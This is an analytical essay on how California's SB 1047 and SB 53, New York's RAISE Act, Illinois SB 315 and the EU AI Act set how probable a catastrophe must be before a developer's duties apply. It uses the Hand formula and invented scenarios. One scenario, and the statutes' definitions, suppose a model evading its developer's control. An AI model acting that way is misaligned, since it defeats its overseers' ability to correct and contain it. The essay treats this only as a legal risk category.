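# How likely must a catastrophe be? The likelihood element in frontier AI statutes

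## What the likelihood element is and which laws contain it

The likelihood element of a legal duty is the part of its wording that sets how probable a harm must be before the duty applies. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written rules for developers of the most capable AI models, aimed partly at very large harms such as a biological attack with mass casualties. All of these rules have a likelihood element, but none expresses it as a number. The main phrases are "unreasonable risk", "foreseeable and material risk" and "systemic risk".

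The rest of the wording can be much more exact. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to a "frontier model", meaning a broadly trained general model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue, including affiliates', is above $500 million. It covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. That harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. The deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

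The Act addresses probability by requiring that the risk be "foreseeable" and "material", but its list of definitions covers neither word. A compliance officer assessing a 1-in-100,000 event can check the model, the company and the death toll against fixed numbers, but must argue about whether the event is likely enough to count.

### Size, probability and their product

A severity threshold is the minimum size of harm a law covers, such as the 50 people or $1 billion in SB 53. The definition treats an incident that kills 51 people the same as one that kills everybody, because both exceed the threshold. Any extra weight for the larger harm has to come from elsewhere in the duty, most obviously from the likelihood element, since a chance too small to be "material" for 51 deaths might be material for 51 million.

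Expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, is the usual way to make that idea precise. A 1-in-100 chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000. An insurer with thousands of similar policies can treat the $10,000 as its average cost per policy. A catastrophe that could happen only once has no such average, which is one reason people disagree about how far expected loss should guide decisions about extreme risks.

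American negligence law has a well-known test built on the same product. In 1947 the federal appeals judge Learned Hand considered a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard, and asked whether its owner should have kept an attendant on it. Hand's answer, now called the Hand formula, compares three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving the precaution out shows a lack of care when

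B < P × L.

Suppose an attendant costs $300 and would eliminate a 1-in-100 chance of a sinking that causes a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is $500, so a careful owner pays for the attendant. If the attendant would only halve the chance, the precaution would prevent just $250 of expected loss, and a careful owner could decline it. The formula is one way of defining "reasonable care", the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Courts often apply that standard without arithmetic, so the formula is better read as an account of what reasonable care involves than as a calculation every judge performs.

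The formula sets no minimum for P. If the probability is a thousand times smaller and the loss a thousand times larger, the result is the same. Lawyers and philosophers have responded to this in opposite ways.

One response is a de minimis floor, a probability below which a risk is legally irrelevant, however large the harm. The name comes from an old maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A rule might, for instance, disregard any risk with an annual probability below one in a million. Above the floor, both the probability and the size of the harm matter.

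The other response is to multiply probability by harm even when the probability is tiny. On this fanatical reading, a large enough possible harm triggers or dominates a duty, however unlikely it is. In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a tiny chance of something vast enough can outweigh any ordinary certainty. Triggering and dominating are separate claims, and a person can accept the first without the second. A one-in-a-billion catastrophe might trigger a developer's duty to assess it and write a paragraph about it. It dominates the duty only if the developer must also put it ahead of much more likely disasters when deciding what to spend on safety.

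### The five instruments in December 2026

The earliest of the American texts is SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", the bill's term for its class of very large harms. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by cost and scale and ignored whether they were deployed in high-risk settings. He did not object to the words "unreasonable risk".

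Exactly a year later California enacted SB 53, which has no ban on release. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk of the harm described above. New York made the same change within a single law. The first version of its RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with a severity threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the deployment ban and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The amended text, the New York State Senate's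 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the entire earlier article.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same definition. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the framework and audit duties take effect a year after the rest.

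The European Union's AI Act, which comes from a different legal tradition, addresses "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Providers of those models can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Act also covers smaller models than the American laws do, since its computing threshold, according to Crowell & Moring, is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

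| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Key phrase | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Ban on release, with duties of reasonable care |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | "foreseeable and material risk" | Disclosure |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 | "foreseeable and material risk" (first version: "unreasonable risk" of critical harm) | Disclosure (first version: ban on deployment) |
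| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028 | "foreseeable and material risk" | Disclosure, with yearly independent audits |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025; power to fine their providers began on 2 August 2026 | "systemic risk" | Assessment and mitigation |

The three state laws require slightly more than disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and is then legally bound by the commitments in it. But the developer writes those commitments itself, and none of the three laws forbids the release of a model because a catastrophe is too likely.

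The type of duty probably affects how people will read the likelihood element. A generous reading of "material" places little burden on a company if the result is that it must discuss the risk in a published framework. A court has far more reason to ask for solid evidence that the harm could really happen if calling a risk "unreasonable" keeps a product off the market.

### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

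No federal statute or order has displaced the state laws, although the federal government has taken several steps towards preempting, or overriding, them. In December 2025 a White House order directed the Federal Communications Commission to start considering a federal reporting standard for AI models that would purport to preempt state rules. Crowell & Moring think it unclear whether such a standard could override state law without a clear delegation of power from Congress. A later executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models.

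*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covers a House draft from June by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care is a negligence concept, so if Congress adopted one, the debate over how likely a catastrophe must be would probably move back towards the terms of SB 1047.

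The state laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act, as Cooley described in the spring. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November, treats SB 53 as a law California is implementing and federal policy as unsettled.

Each state law allows a developer to meet certain duties by following a federal standard that state officials have designated. In California and New York, this covers only incident reporting, so the definition of catastrophic risk would still govern a developer's framework. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of the whole Act on several conditions, including that the standard require independent audits at least as strict as the Act's.

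### Three scenarios

Three invented scenarios show how the likelihood element applies. Their figures are illustrative and should not be cited as estimates of how likely any of these events is.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Harm if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a model carries out an autonomous cyberattack on a power grid | 1 in 200 | $2 billion in damage | $10 million |
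| B: a model gives expert help with the release of a biological weapon | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 deaths | 0.1 deaths |
| C: a model escapes its developer's control | 1 in 1 billion | 8 billion deaths | 8 deaths |

The last column is the probability multiplied by the harm. For the grid attack, $2 billion divided by 200 is $10 million. For the biological release, 10,000 deaths divided by 100,000 is 0.1 deaths, or one every ten years on average. For the escape, 8 billion deaths divided by 1 billion is 8 deaths.

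Each scenario matches one of the three kinds of conduct in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk and is well above the severity threshold. All three would also be large enough to count as critical harms under SB 1047 and the first New York bill. Since all three are severe enough, the likelihood element determines which of them an American developer has to deal with.

The grid attack's probability is the easiest of the three to handle. At 1 in 200 a year, the attack has roughly a 10% chance of happening at least once in two decades, and insurers and engineers routinely deal with risks like this. But its expected loss is in dollars, so ranking it against the other two requires putting a money value on a life.

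The escape is 10,000 times less likely than the biological release but would kill 800,000 times as many people, so it has 80 times the expected deaths. A de minimis floor of one in a million a year would keep the release and exclude the escape, despite the escape's greater expected loss of life. Without a floor, the escape ranks first by expected loss unless its probability is below 1 in 80 billion a year. That ranking is fragile, because the release would have more expected deaths if the true probability of the escape were a hundredth of the figure in the table. It is hard to see what evidence would let a developer, an auditor or a judge distinguish a chance of one in a billion from one in a hundred billion.

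## Working out what the probability is a probability of

Each of the three scenarios comes with a probability per year, but none of the laws specifies a year. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster could refer to this week or to the whole time a model is in use, and to one model or to everything a company has released. Before deciding whether a risk is "unreasonable", "material" or "systemic", a developer has to fix five things:

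- the event, meaning which harms count;
- the causal link, meaning how much the model must have to do with the harm;
- the period in which the harm might happen;
- the unit, meaning one model or all of a developer's models;
- the baseline, meaning the alternatives and safeguards that the estimate takes for granted.

### The event

| Instrument | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
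| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | No: a "series of cyberattacks" could count together |
| First RAISE Act | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | No such rule |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| EU AI Act | No figure | No figure | No such rule |

SB 1047 had the least precise severity threshold of the American texts. The California Legislature did not specify how many deaths counted as "mass casualties", so an incident that killed 60 people might or might not have qualified. The $500 million alternative applied to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, but not to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack with one of these weapons that closed a city but killed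 few people could have qualified only under a catch-all for other grave harms "of comparable severity".

The words "from a single incident" in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) can exclude a series of smaller harms. Suppose a model, acting on its own, attacks 40 water utilities over several months and does $30 million of damage to each, a total of $1.2 billion. SB 1047 would have counted the attacks together. The first RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate printed it, had no single-incident rule, so the total would arguably have met its $1 billion threshold too. Under SB 53, each attack falls far below the threshold unless a court treats the whole campaign as a "single incident", a term SB 53 does not define.

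Summaries of the laws can be imprecise about this threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* gives California's as "50+ deaths", but the statute covers events in which at least 51 people are killed or seriously injured. New York and Illinois share California's definition, so the same event counts there too.

The definition covers an incident in which a model does "any of the following", which suggests that the relevant probability is the chance of at least one qualifying harm by any of the listed routes. For a developer facing all three scenarios, that chance is about 1 in 200 a year, nearly all of it from the grid attack. Assessing each route separately gives smaller numbers, and a developer that divided its risks finely enough could bring each one below almost any probability threshold.

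European law defines the event much less precisely. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A systemic risk must have a "significant impact on the Union market", but the definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial loss. *Recital 110*, in the Act's preamble, mentions major accidents, effects on democratic processes and the spread of false content. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), providers write their own scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, so two providers could report different probabilities for the same risk because they had described different events.

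### The causal link

A catastrophe counts only if it is closely enough connected to the developer's model. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model or its developer's handling of it. SB 53 uses "materially contribute". None of the texts defines either phrase. In ordinary English, enabling a harm means making it possible or much easier, while contributing to it can mean playing one part among several. On that reading, SB 53 covers more, since a model can contribute to an attack that would have been possible without it.

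SB 53 requires both the risk and the model's contribution to the harm to be material. A model that would play a central part in a very improbable attack meets the contribution requirement, but the attack may be too unlikely for the risk to be material. If the model would give only trivial help with a fairly likely attack, the likelihood may be sufficient, but the contribution is not material.

Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* is the best guide to "materially enabled." Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He considers a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and access to the original did not help, ordinary tort law (the law of civil wrongs) would not hold the original developer responsible. Calvin writes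 that the bill did not aim to change that. Because the original model in his example gave no help at all, the example leaves open whether cutting a weapons project from twelve months to ten would be material.

The first RAISE Act had an extra rule for harms that a human inflicts, such as an attack by a terrorist following a model's advice. The harm counted only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it, the human's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The word "probable" put a second likelihood element inside the causal link. Read literally, it could have excluded the biological release in scenario B, since few people would call misuse with a 1-in-100,000 chance probable. A court might well have read it less literally,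 because judges often use "probable consequence" for results that were merely foreseeable. The amended Act has no such rule.

#### Public information and combined software

SB 1047's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. Calvin explains that the exclusion would not have applied if only people with highly specialised skills could access the information. If a model combined obscure virology papers into expert guidance for making and releasing a bioweapon, the resulting attack would still have been a critical harm.

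SB 53 does not use SB 1047's ordinary-person test. It excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere. Calvin's virology example would probably have the same result under SB 53, because scattered papers are not much like a set of worked-out instructions. But if a model repeated a complete protocol printed in a specialist journal, SB 53 would seem to exclude the resulting harm, while SB 1047 might not have done so if an ordinary person could not reasonably have found the protocol.

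The laws also differ on whether another AI model counts as an alternative source. SB 1047 ruled out only covered models (the large, expensive models it regulated) and their derivatives. SB 53 requires a source "other than a foundation model", a term it defines without a minimum size. A developer therefore cannot use SB 53's exclusion by showing that a small, free chatbot already gives the same answer, although the developer could still argue that its own model's contribution was immaterial. The first RAISE Act had no public-information exclusion.

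SB 1047 and all three current state laws also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If a hacking program used a frontier model only to translate its menus, the model's developer would have a good case for exclusion.

Under these rules, the question is largely how much risk the model adds. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 10 in 10,000 a year without the model and 11 in 10,000 with it. The model adds 1 in 10,000, and it would be wrong to test the whole 11 in 10,000 against the likelihood element.

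The added risk can still differ from the risk to which the model contributes. For example, attackers might use the model in 5 of those 11 cases, and 4 of those 5 attacks might have succeeded without it. If the model helped substantially each time, the risk to which it materially contributed is 5 in 10,000, but the added risk is only 1 in 10,000. The wording of SB 53 fits the larger figure better. A developer that reports the smaller figure should explain why it left out attacks to which its model materially contributed.

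European law has a similar filter. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting call this requirement the core of the definition. On their account, a danger that much weaker models already pose would not be a systemic risk.

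### The period

None of the laws sets a period within which the harm must occur. SB 53 refers to a risk that a developer's activities "will materially contribute" to the harm but gives no date, and neither did SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act. The European Commission's Code requires providers to estimate the probability of harm, but its examples of acceptable formats, which include "probability: unlikely" and a percentage range, also give no period. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act comes closest, since it recognises that systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model".

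Several deadlines in the laws look like risk periods but govern how often a company checks its work. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and send the state summaries of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. The Code requires a provider to reassess its framework at least every 12 months, taking into account how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. These deadlines do not permit a company to ignore a catastrophe that would probably come later.

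The most natural period for a release decision is the whole time the model will be available, because the decision exposes people to the risk for that long. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, that period ends when the developer withdraws it, but if anyone can download the model, there is no clear end. A yearly probability is easier to compare with other risks, so a careful assessment would give that as well.

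### The unit

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a frontier model", in the singular, and the report that accompanies a release summarises risks from that model. But the Act's ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk "from its frontier models", and the internal-use summaries also refer to models in the plural. The better reading is that the definition concerns the risk from one model, though the plural wording gives some support to combining the risks from all of a developer's models.

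SB 1047 also applied model by model, but a model's "derivatives" included unmodified copies, copies with limited fine-tuning (further training on additional data) and copies combined with other software. The first RAISE Act banned deploying a model if "doing so" would create an unreasonable risk, which suggests that the relevant risk is the risk from that one deployment. The Code covers risks "stemming from the model" and requires a judgement on each identified risk and on "the overall systemic risk". The overall judgement combines the different risks from one model, such as biological and cyber risk, but not the risks from different models.

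The choice of period and unit can change the answer by a factor of a thousand or more. Take a model with a one-in-a-million chance each week of causing a qualifying catastrophe. Its chance of causing at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^52 ≈ 0.000052,

or about 1 in 19,000. If the developer runs 20 similar models with independent risks, the exponent becomes 1,040 and the chance rises to about 1 in 960.

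| What the probability covers | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One model for a week | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One model for a year | About 1 in 19,000 |
| One model for three years | About 1 in 6,400 |
| 20 models for a year | About 1 in 960 |
| 20 models for three years | About 1 in 320 |

Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 10,000, a figure that does not come from any of these laws. The model's probability of causing a catastrophe is below the cut-off over a week or a year, but above it over three years. The combined probability for all 20 models is well above it over one year.

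Each choice has a drawback. A weekly cut-off is very lenient, since 1 in 10,000 a week amounts to about 1 in 190 a year. A yearly cut-off for each model lets a company keep releasing models that pass while its total risk grows. A yearly cut-off for the whole company prevents that, but each of the 20 models would have to stay below about 1 in 200,000, while a rival with one model could release something 20 times as dangerous. If the state definitions support a cut-off at all, they best fit one for each model.

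The 1-in-960 figure also depends on the models failing independently. Twenty models that a company built in the same way may share a weakness, and one published trick might work on them all. If they could only fail together, the chance for the group would still be 1 in 19,000 a year, though the harm might be greater. Attackers may also target the newest model and ignore the other 19, in which case adding up 20 equal risks overstates the total.

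### The baseline: before or after safeguards

The public-information exclusions settle part of the baseline by removing what people could already find, but they leave open whether to measure the risk with the developer's safeguards working, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. Suppose a model without safeguards has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of enabling a biological release, and safeguards prevent 99 in 100 of those releases. The residual risk, meaning what remains with safeguards in place, is 1 in 100,000, the figure in scenario B. The developer can truthfully give either probability.

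SB 53 appears to need both an assessment of the model without safeguards and an estimate of the residual risk with them. A framework must describe how the developer assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities and then how it applies mitigations "based on the results". That order implies assessing the model without safeguards first, because a developer cannot sensibly choose mitigations from results that already assume them. The definition of catastrophic risk, however, concerns the developer's actual "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, and companies normally deploy models with safeguards. The sensible reading is that capabilities without safeguards determine which risks a framework must address, while residual risk determines whether the safeguards are good enough. The estimate of residual risk must also account for theft, because the definition covers "storage"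 and a thief with a copy of the model may be able to remove its safeguards.

SB 1047 required testing that took safeguards into account "as appropriate", along with a separate assessment of whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The bill also imposed a duty to take reasonable care to implement safeguards, so its release ban most naturally concerned the risk that remained after safeguards. The first RAISE Act had the same structure.

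Of these texts, only the Code expressly requires a comparison. A provider's report to the EU's AI Office must compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited", meaning after testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. Providers must also add a safety margin that allows for people circumventing or disabling the mitigations. In the biological example, a 1-in-50 chance that the safeguards fail completely for the year would raise the risk from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 34,000, and most of that risk would come from the possibility of safeguard failure.

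### Capabilities that "could pose" a risk

SB 53 adds one more layer, because a framework must cover how the developer identifies "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material risk of materially contributing to mass deaths or enormous damage. The mitigation provision similarly refers to "the potential for catastrophic risks". The New York State Senate's amending bill, *Senate Bill S8828* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 use the same words.

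The word "could" matters when a developer is unsure what its model can do. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has an undetected ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that this ability would create a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of mass deaths. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000, which the developer might consider immaterial. But the wording supports asking first whether a 1-in-1,000 risk would be material, and then whether the model could have the capability that poses it. If both answers are yes, the framework has to address the capability despite the much lower overall probability.

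This broader reading changes what a framework covers, but not the definition of catastrophic risk, which the ban on false statements uses without "could". It still excludes a capability that would create no foreseeable and material risk even if the model had it. The escape in scenario C might qualify if its one-in-a-billion probability came from a one-in-a-million chance that the model has the necessary ability and a one-in-a-thousand chance of escape if it does. But a court might reasonably doubt that "could" extends to a one-in-a-million possibility.

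## Applying "unreasonable risk of critical harm": SB 1047 and the first New York bill

Between SB 1047's introduction in February 2024 and the Legislature's final votes in August, the focus of its test shifted from whether a model had a dangerous ability to how carefully the developer had behaved and how likely the model was to cause a critical harm. The later version reached Governor Newsom.

### From excluding a possibility to taking care

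The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as it stood on 8 April, required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about its model. To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, meaning an ability that would make a catastrophe significantly easier to cause. It also had to exclude the possibility that the model came close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and possible later changes to the model.

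That wording allowed very little doubt about whether a model had a dangerous ability. It set no minimum probability, so only the word "reasonably" kept far-fetched possibilities from counting. Suppose tests leave a 1% chance that a model has a hidden ability to guide a bioweapon project. The developer could hardly claim to have excluded that possibility, even if it thought that a model with this ability would contribute to an attack only once in a thousand years.

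But a developer that could not make the determination could still train and release its model after adding cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 2 April, committee staff expected most developers to be in this position before training. These developers had to hold back only if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that someone could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. That phrase later became the bill's central test, but in this version it was a backstop. Staff also worried that the bill would be hard to interpret because so many of its definitions used words like "reasonable".

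On 5 June the California Legislature relaxed the wording. A developer could now claim a "limited duty exemption", the new name for the positive determination, by giving "reasonable assurance" that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Under the amended bill, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Accountants use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. If practical certainty means, for illustration, being 99% sure, a developer could have somewhat more than 1% doubt and still qualify. That doubt concerned the capability, so the chance of a catastrophe could be much smaller. For example, if there is a 5% chance that the capability exists, and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack if it does, the chance of an attack is 1 in 20,000 a year.

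Two weeks later, amendments set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) removed the exemption. Every developer of a covered model would instead need a protocol giving reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. A model with a dangerous capability could now meet this standard if safeguards kept the risk low enough.

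The August amendments replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care. Calvin explains that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers cannot foresee every harm. The change moved the standard from a developer's degree of confidence to its conduct, so the amended bill no longer required any particular level of confidence. Two developers with the same 5% doubt about a capability could fare differently if one had tested thoroughly and the other had barely tested.

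| Version of SB 1047 | What the developer had to do | Doubt it left room for |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or accept extra duties | Only far-fetched possibilities |
| 5 June 2024 | Give "reasonable assurance" that there was no hazardous capability, or accept extra duties | Some real doubt |
| Assembly committee amendments, June 2024 | Give reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk | Some real doubt, and even a known capability if the risk stayed low |
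| Final text, August 2024 | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk | No set level of confidence |

The verb in the release ban also changed. The April draft concerned a risk that someone "may be able to" use the model to cause a critical harm. The June committee amendments changed this to a risk that the model "can" cause or enable one, and the final text to a risk that it "will" cause or materially enable one. If a model can certainly guide the making of a pathogen, but the chance that anyone will use it to kill thousands is only 1 in 100,000 each year, the relevant probability is close to 100% under "can" and 1 in 100,000 a year under "will". For an unlikely catastrophe, this change matters at least as much as the move from assurance to care.

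### Did developers have to prove their models safe?

Opponents argued throughout 2024 that the bill demanded proof of safety. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that the limited duty exemption would make developers "guarantee that their models cannot be misused", even before training began. Caltech researchers opposed to the bill wrote that the necessary confidence was "virtually impossible" to reach.

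Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, replies to the Caltech letter. It accepts that nobody can prove every possible use of a model safe. But when the letter appeared, the bill required only reasonable assurance and expressly ruled out requiring full or practical certainty. Brookings thinks the letter's misreading probably helped push reasonable assurance out of the bill. In its view, the change made the bill less rigorous about safety but more legally certain, because courts have centuries of precedent on reasonable care.

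Brookings is right about the text. The final bill required developers to give the attorney general an annual estimate of how likely their own protocol was to fail to prevent a critical harm, even if they followed it. That estimate would have been pointless if developers had to prove safety. The opponents' complaint fits the April draft better, since excluding a possibility comes close to proving a negative.

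Opponents also had practical objections. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers had to decide about the exemption before training a model, when they could not yet test it. Senate staff answered that a developer had only to determine *whether* it could make the safety determination. The Assembly committee also found the timing confusing, and removed the exemption partly for that reason. In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the ranking member of the House Science Committee, objected that standardised tests for critical harm did not yet exist. No wording of the likelihood standard could answer that objection, because a developer without good tests cannot reliably estimate an "unreasonable risk" either.

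The argument continued after the August amendments. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and its co-signatories wrote that developers would have to provide "reasonable care" that their models would not create harm. This treats care as a promise about results, but a careful driver can still hit a pedestrian without being negligent. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked a better question in its veto request: could release ever be reasonable if a developer "cannot totally eliminate the possibility of a critical harm"? It must sometimes be, because a ban on releasing models with any risk at all would not need the word "unreasonable". But the bill gave developers no figure for how much risk could remain.

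At the time, company officers had to sign the yearly certification under penalty of perjury. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned that they could face criminal liability for leaving out a dire consequence, "regardless of likelihood". The bill's wording was narrower than that, since it covered harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable", and Brookings notes that perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false. The Legislature dropped the perjury penalty in August but kept the assessment. Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every risk they could think of, which would make the lists less informative. That seems plausible, particularly for a list without probabilities.

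### Three steps in the final text

The California Legislature's final text set several requirements for developers to meet before releasing a model. One was to take reasonable care that the model's actions, and any resulting critical harms, could be traced back to it. The duty to assess the model, the duty to implement safeguards and the release ban are the three that matter for the likelihood element. All of these requirements also applied before a developer used the model internally for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a company would have had to meet them before using a new model to write its own software.

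The developer first had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. This step concerned what the model could do, so a model could be reasonably capable of enabling an attack even if almost nobody would attempt it. A positive finding did not prevent release, but the developer had to report it to the attorney general in its statement of compliance.

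The next provision required developers to take reasonable care to implement "appropriate safeguards" against critical harms. It did not contain the words "unreasonable risk", so a cheap safeguard against a remote catastrophe could be compulsory even if the risk without it was too small to block the release. For example, if a simple filter would cut the chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, a developer would probably have to install it, whether or not the original risk was unreasonable.

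Finally, section 22603(c) prohibited using or releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The spring drafts also prohibited training such a model, but the final text allowed it, subject to the duties of care.

### A negligence rule or a separate limit on risk?

The duty to implement safeguards refers to reasonable care, but the release ban does not. A developer that had taken every sensible precaution would have complied with the ban if it was only a negligence rule, but might still have had to keep its model off the market if the ban was a separate limit.

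The wording favours reading "unreasonable risk" as a separate limit. Courts usually assume that a legislature meant something by using a phrase in one provision and leaving it out of the next. The bill's factors for judging a developer's conduct applied only to whether it had "exercised reasonable care". The bill also protected employees who reported a model with an unreasonable risk even if their employer had broken no law, so an unreasonable risk could exist without any misconduct.

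The drafting history supports it too. Earlier versions required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that this only required a developer to "try their best not to release it", and replaced the wording with an outright prohibition.

However, "unreasonable risk" is a negligence term. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes it as an extremely common legal standard, meaning a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. That definition is circular, but it suggests that ordinary negligence law would determine which risks are unreasonable.

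The two readings mostly give the same result when the developer knows about the danger. If a model has a 1-in-50 chance of causing mass casualties and no affordable safeguard reduces it, a reasonable person would not release the model, so releasing it would be negligent anyway. The readings differ more when the danger is hidden. If a developer runs the best tests available, finds nothing, and releases a model with an ability that nobody could have detected, the developer has not been negligent. But section 22603(c), read literally, applied wherever there "is" an unreasonable risk, whatever the developer knew.

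A court would probably not have adopted that literal reading. A probability is an estimate from evidence, and before release a developer can use only the evidence that a reasonable developer would have. The most sensible reading is that the ban was a separate limit, which careful work alone could not satisfy. A court would still have applied it using the evidence reasonably available at the time. No court has decided the question, because SB 1047 never became law.

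### When negligence law calls a risk unreasonable

The Restatements are the main guides to negligence law. They are summaries of American common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow them but do not have to.

Under section 291 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), a risk is unreasonable if its magnitude outweighs the usefulness of the act, or of the particular way it is done. Neighbouring sections list the factors for each. The magnitude of the risk depends on the chance and extent of harm, the number of people it would affect, and the importance of the interests at stake. The usefulness of the act depends on the social value of its aim, its chance of achieving that aim, and whether a less dangerous course would do as well.

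Section 3 of the Restatement (Third), in the volume on physical and emotional harm, lists three main factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would reduce it. The Hand formula uses the same three quantities, but section 3 does not require anyone to calculate with them. The word "foreseeable" limits the inquiry to what a reasonable person could have anticipated.

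A model's benefits therefore count in deciding whether its risk is unreasonable, though the two Restatements treat them differently. Section 291 weighs them directly against the risk. Under section 3 they are part of the burden of a precaution, because withholding a model as a precaution would deprive the public of them. The findings at the start of SB 1047 support counting benefits. In them, the California Legislature mentioned medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, and described the state's role as securing AI's benefits while "avoiding the most severe risks".

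But only the benefits that a safer alternative would sacrifice should count. Suppose an unrestricted release of a biology model would help 1,000 laboratories, and a release limited to vetted users would help 950 of them. The developer can weigh only the benefit to the other 50 against the extra risk of the unrestricted release.

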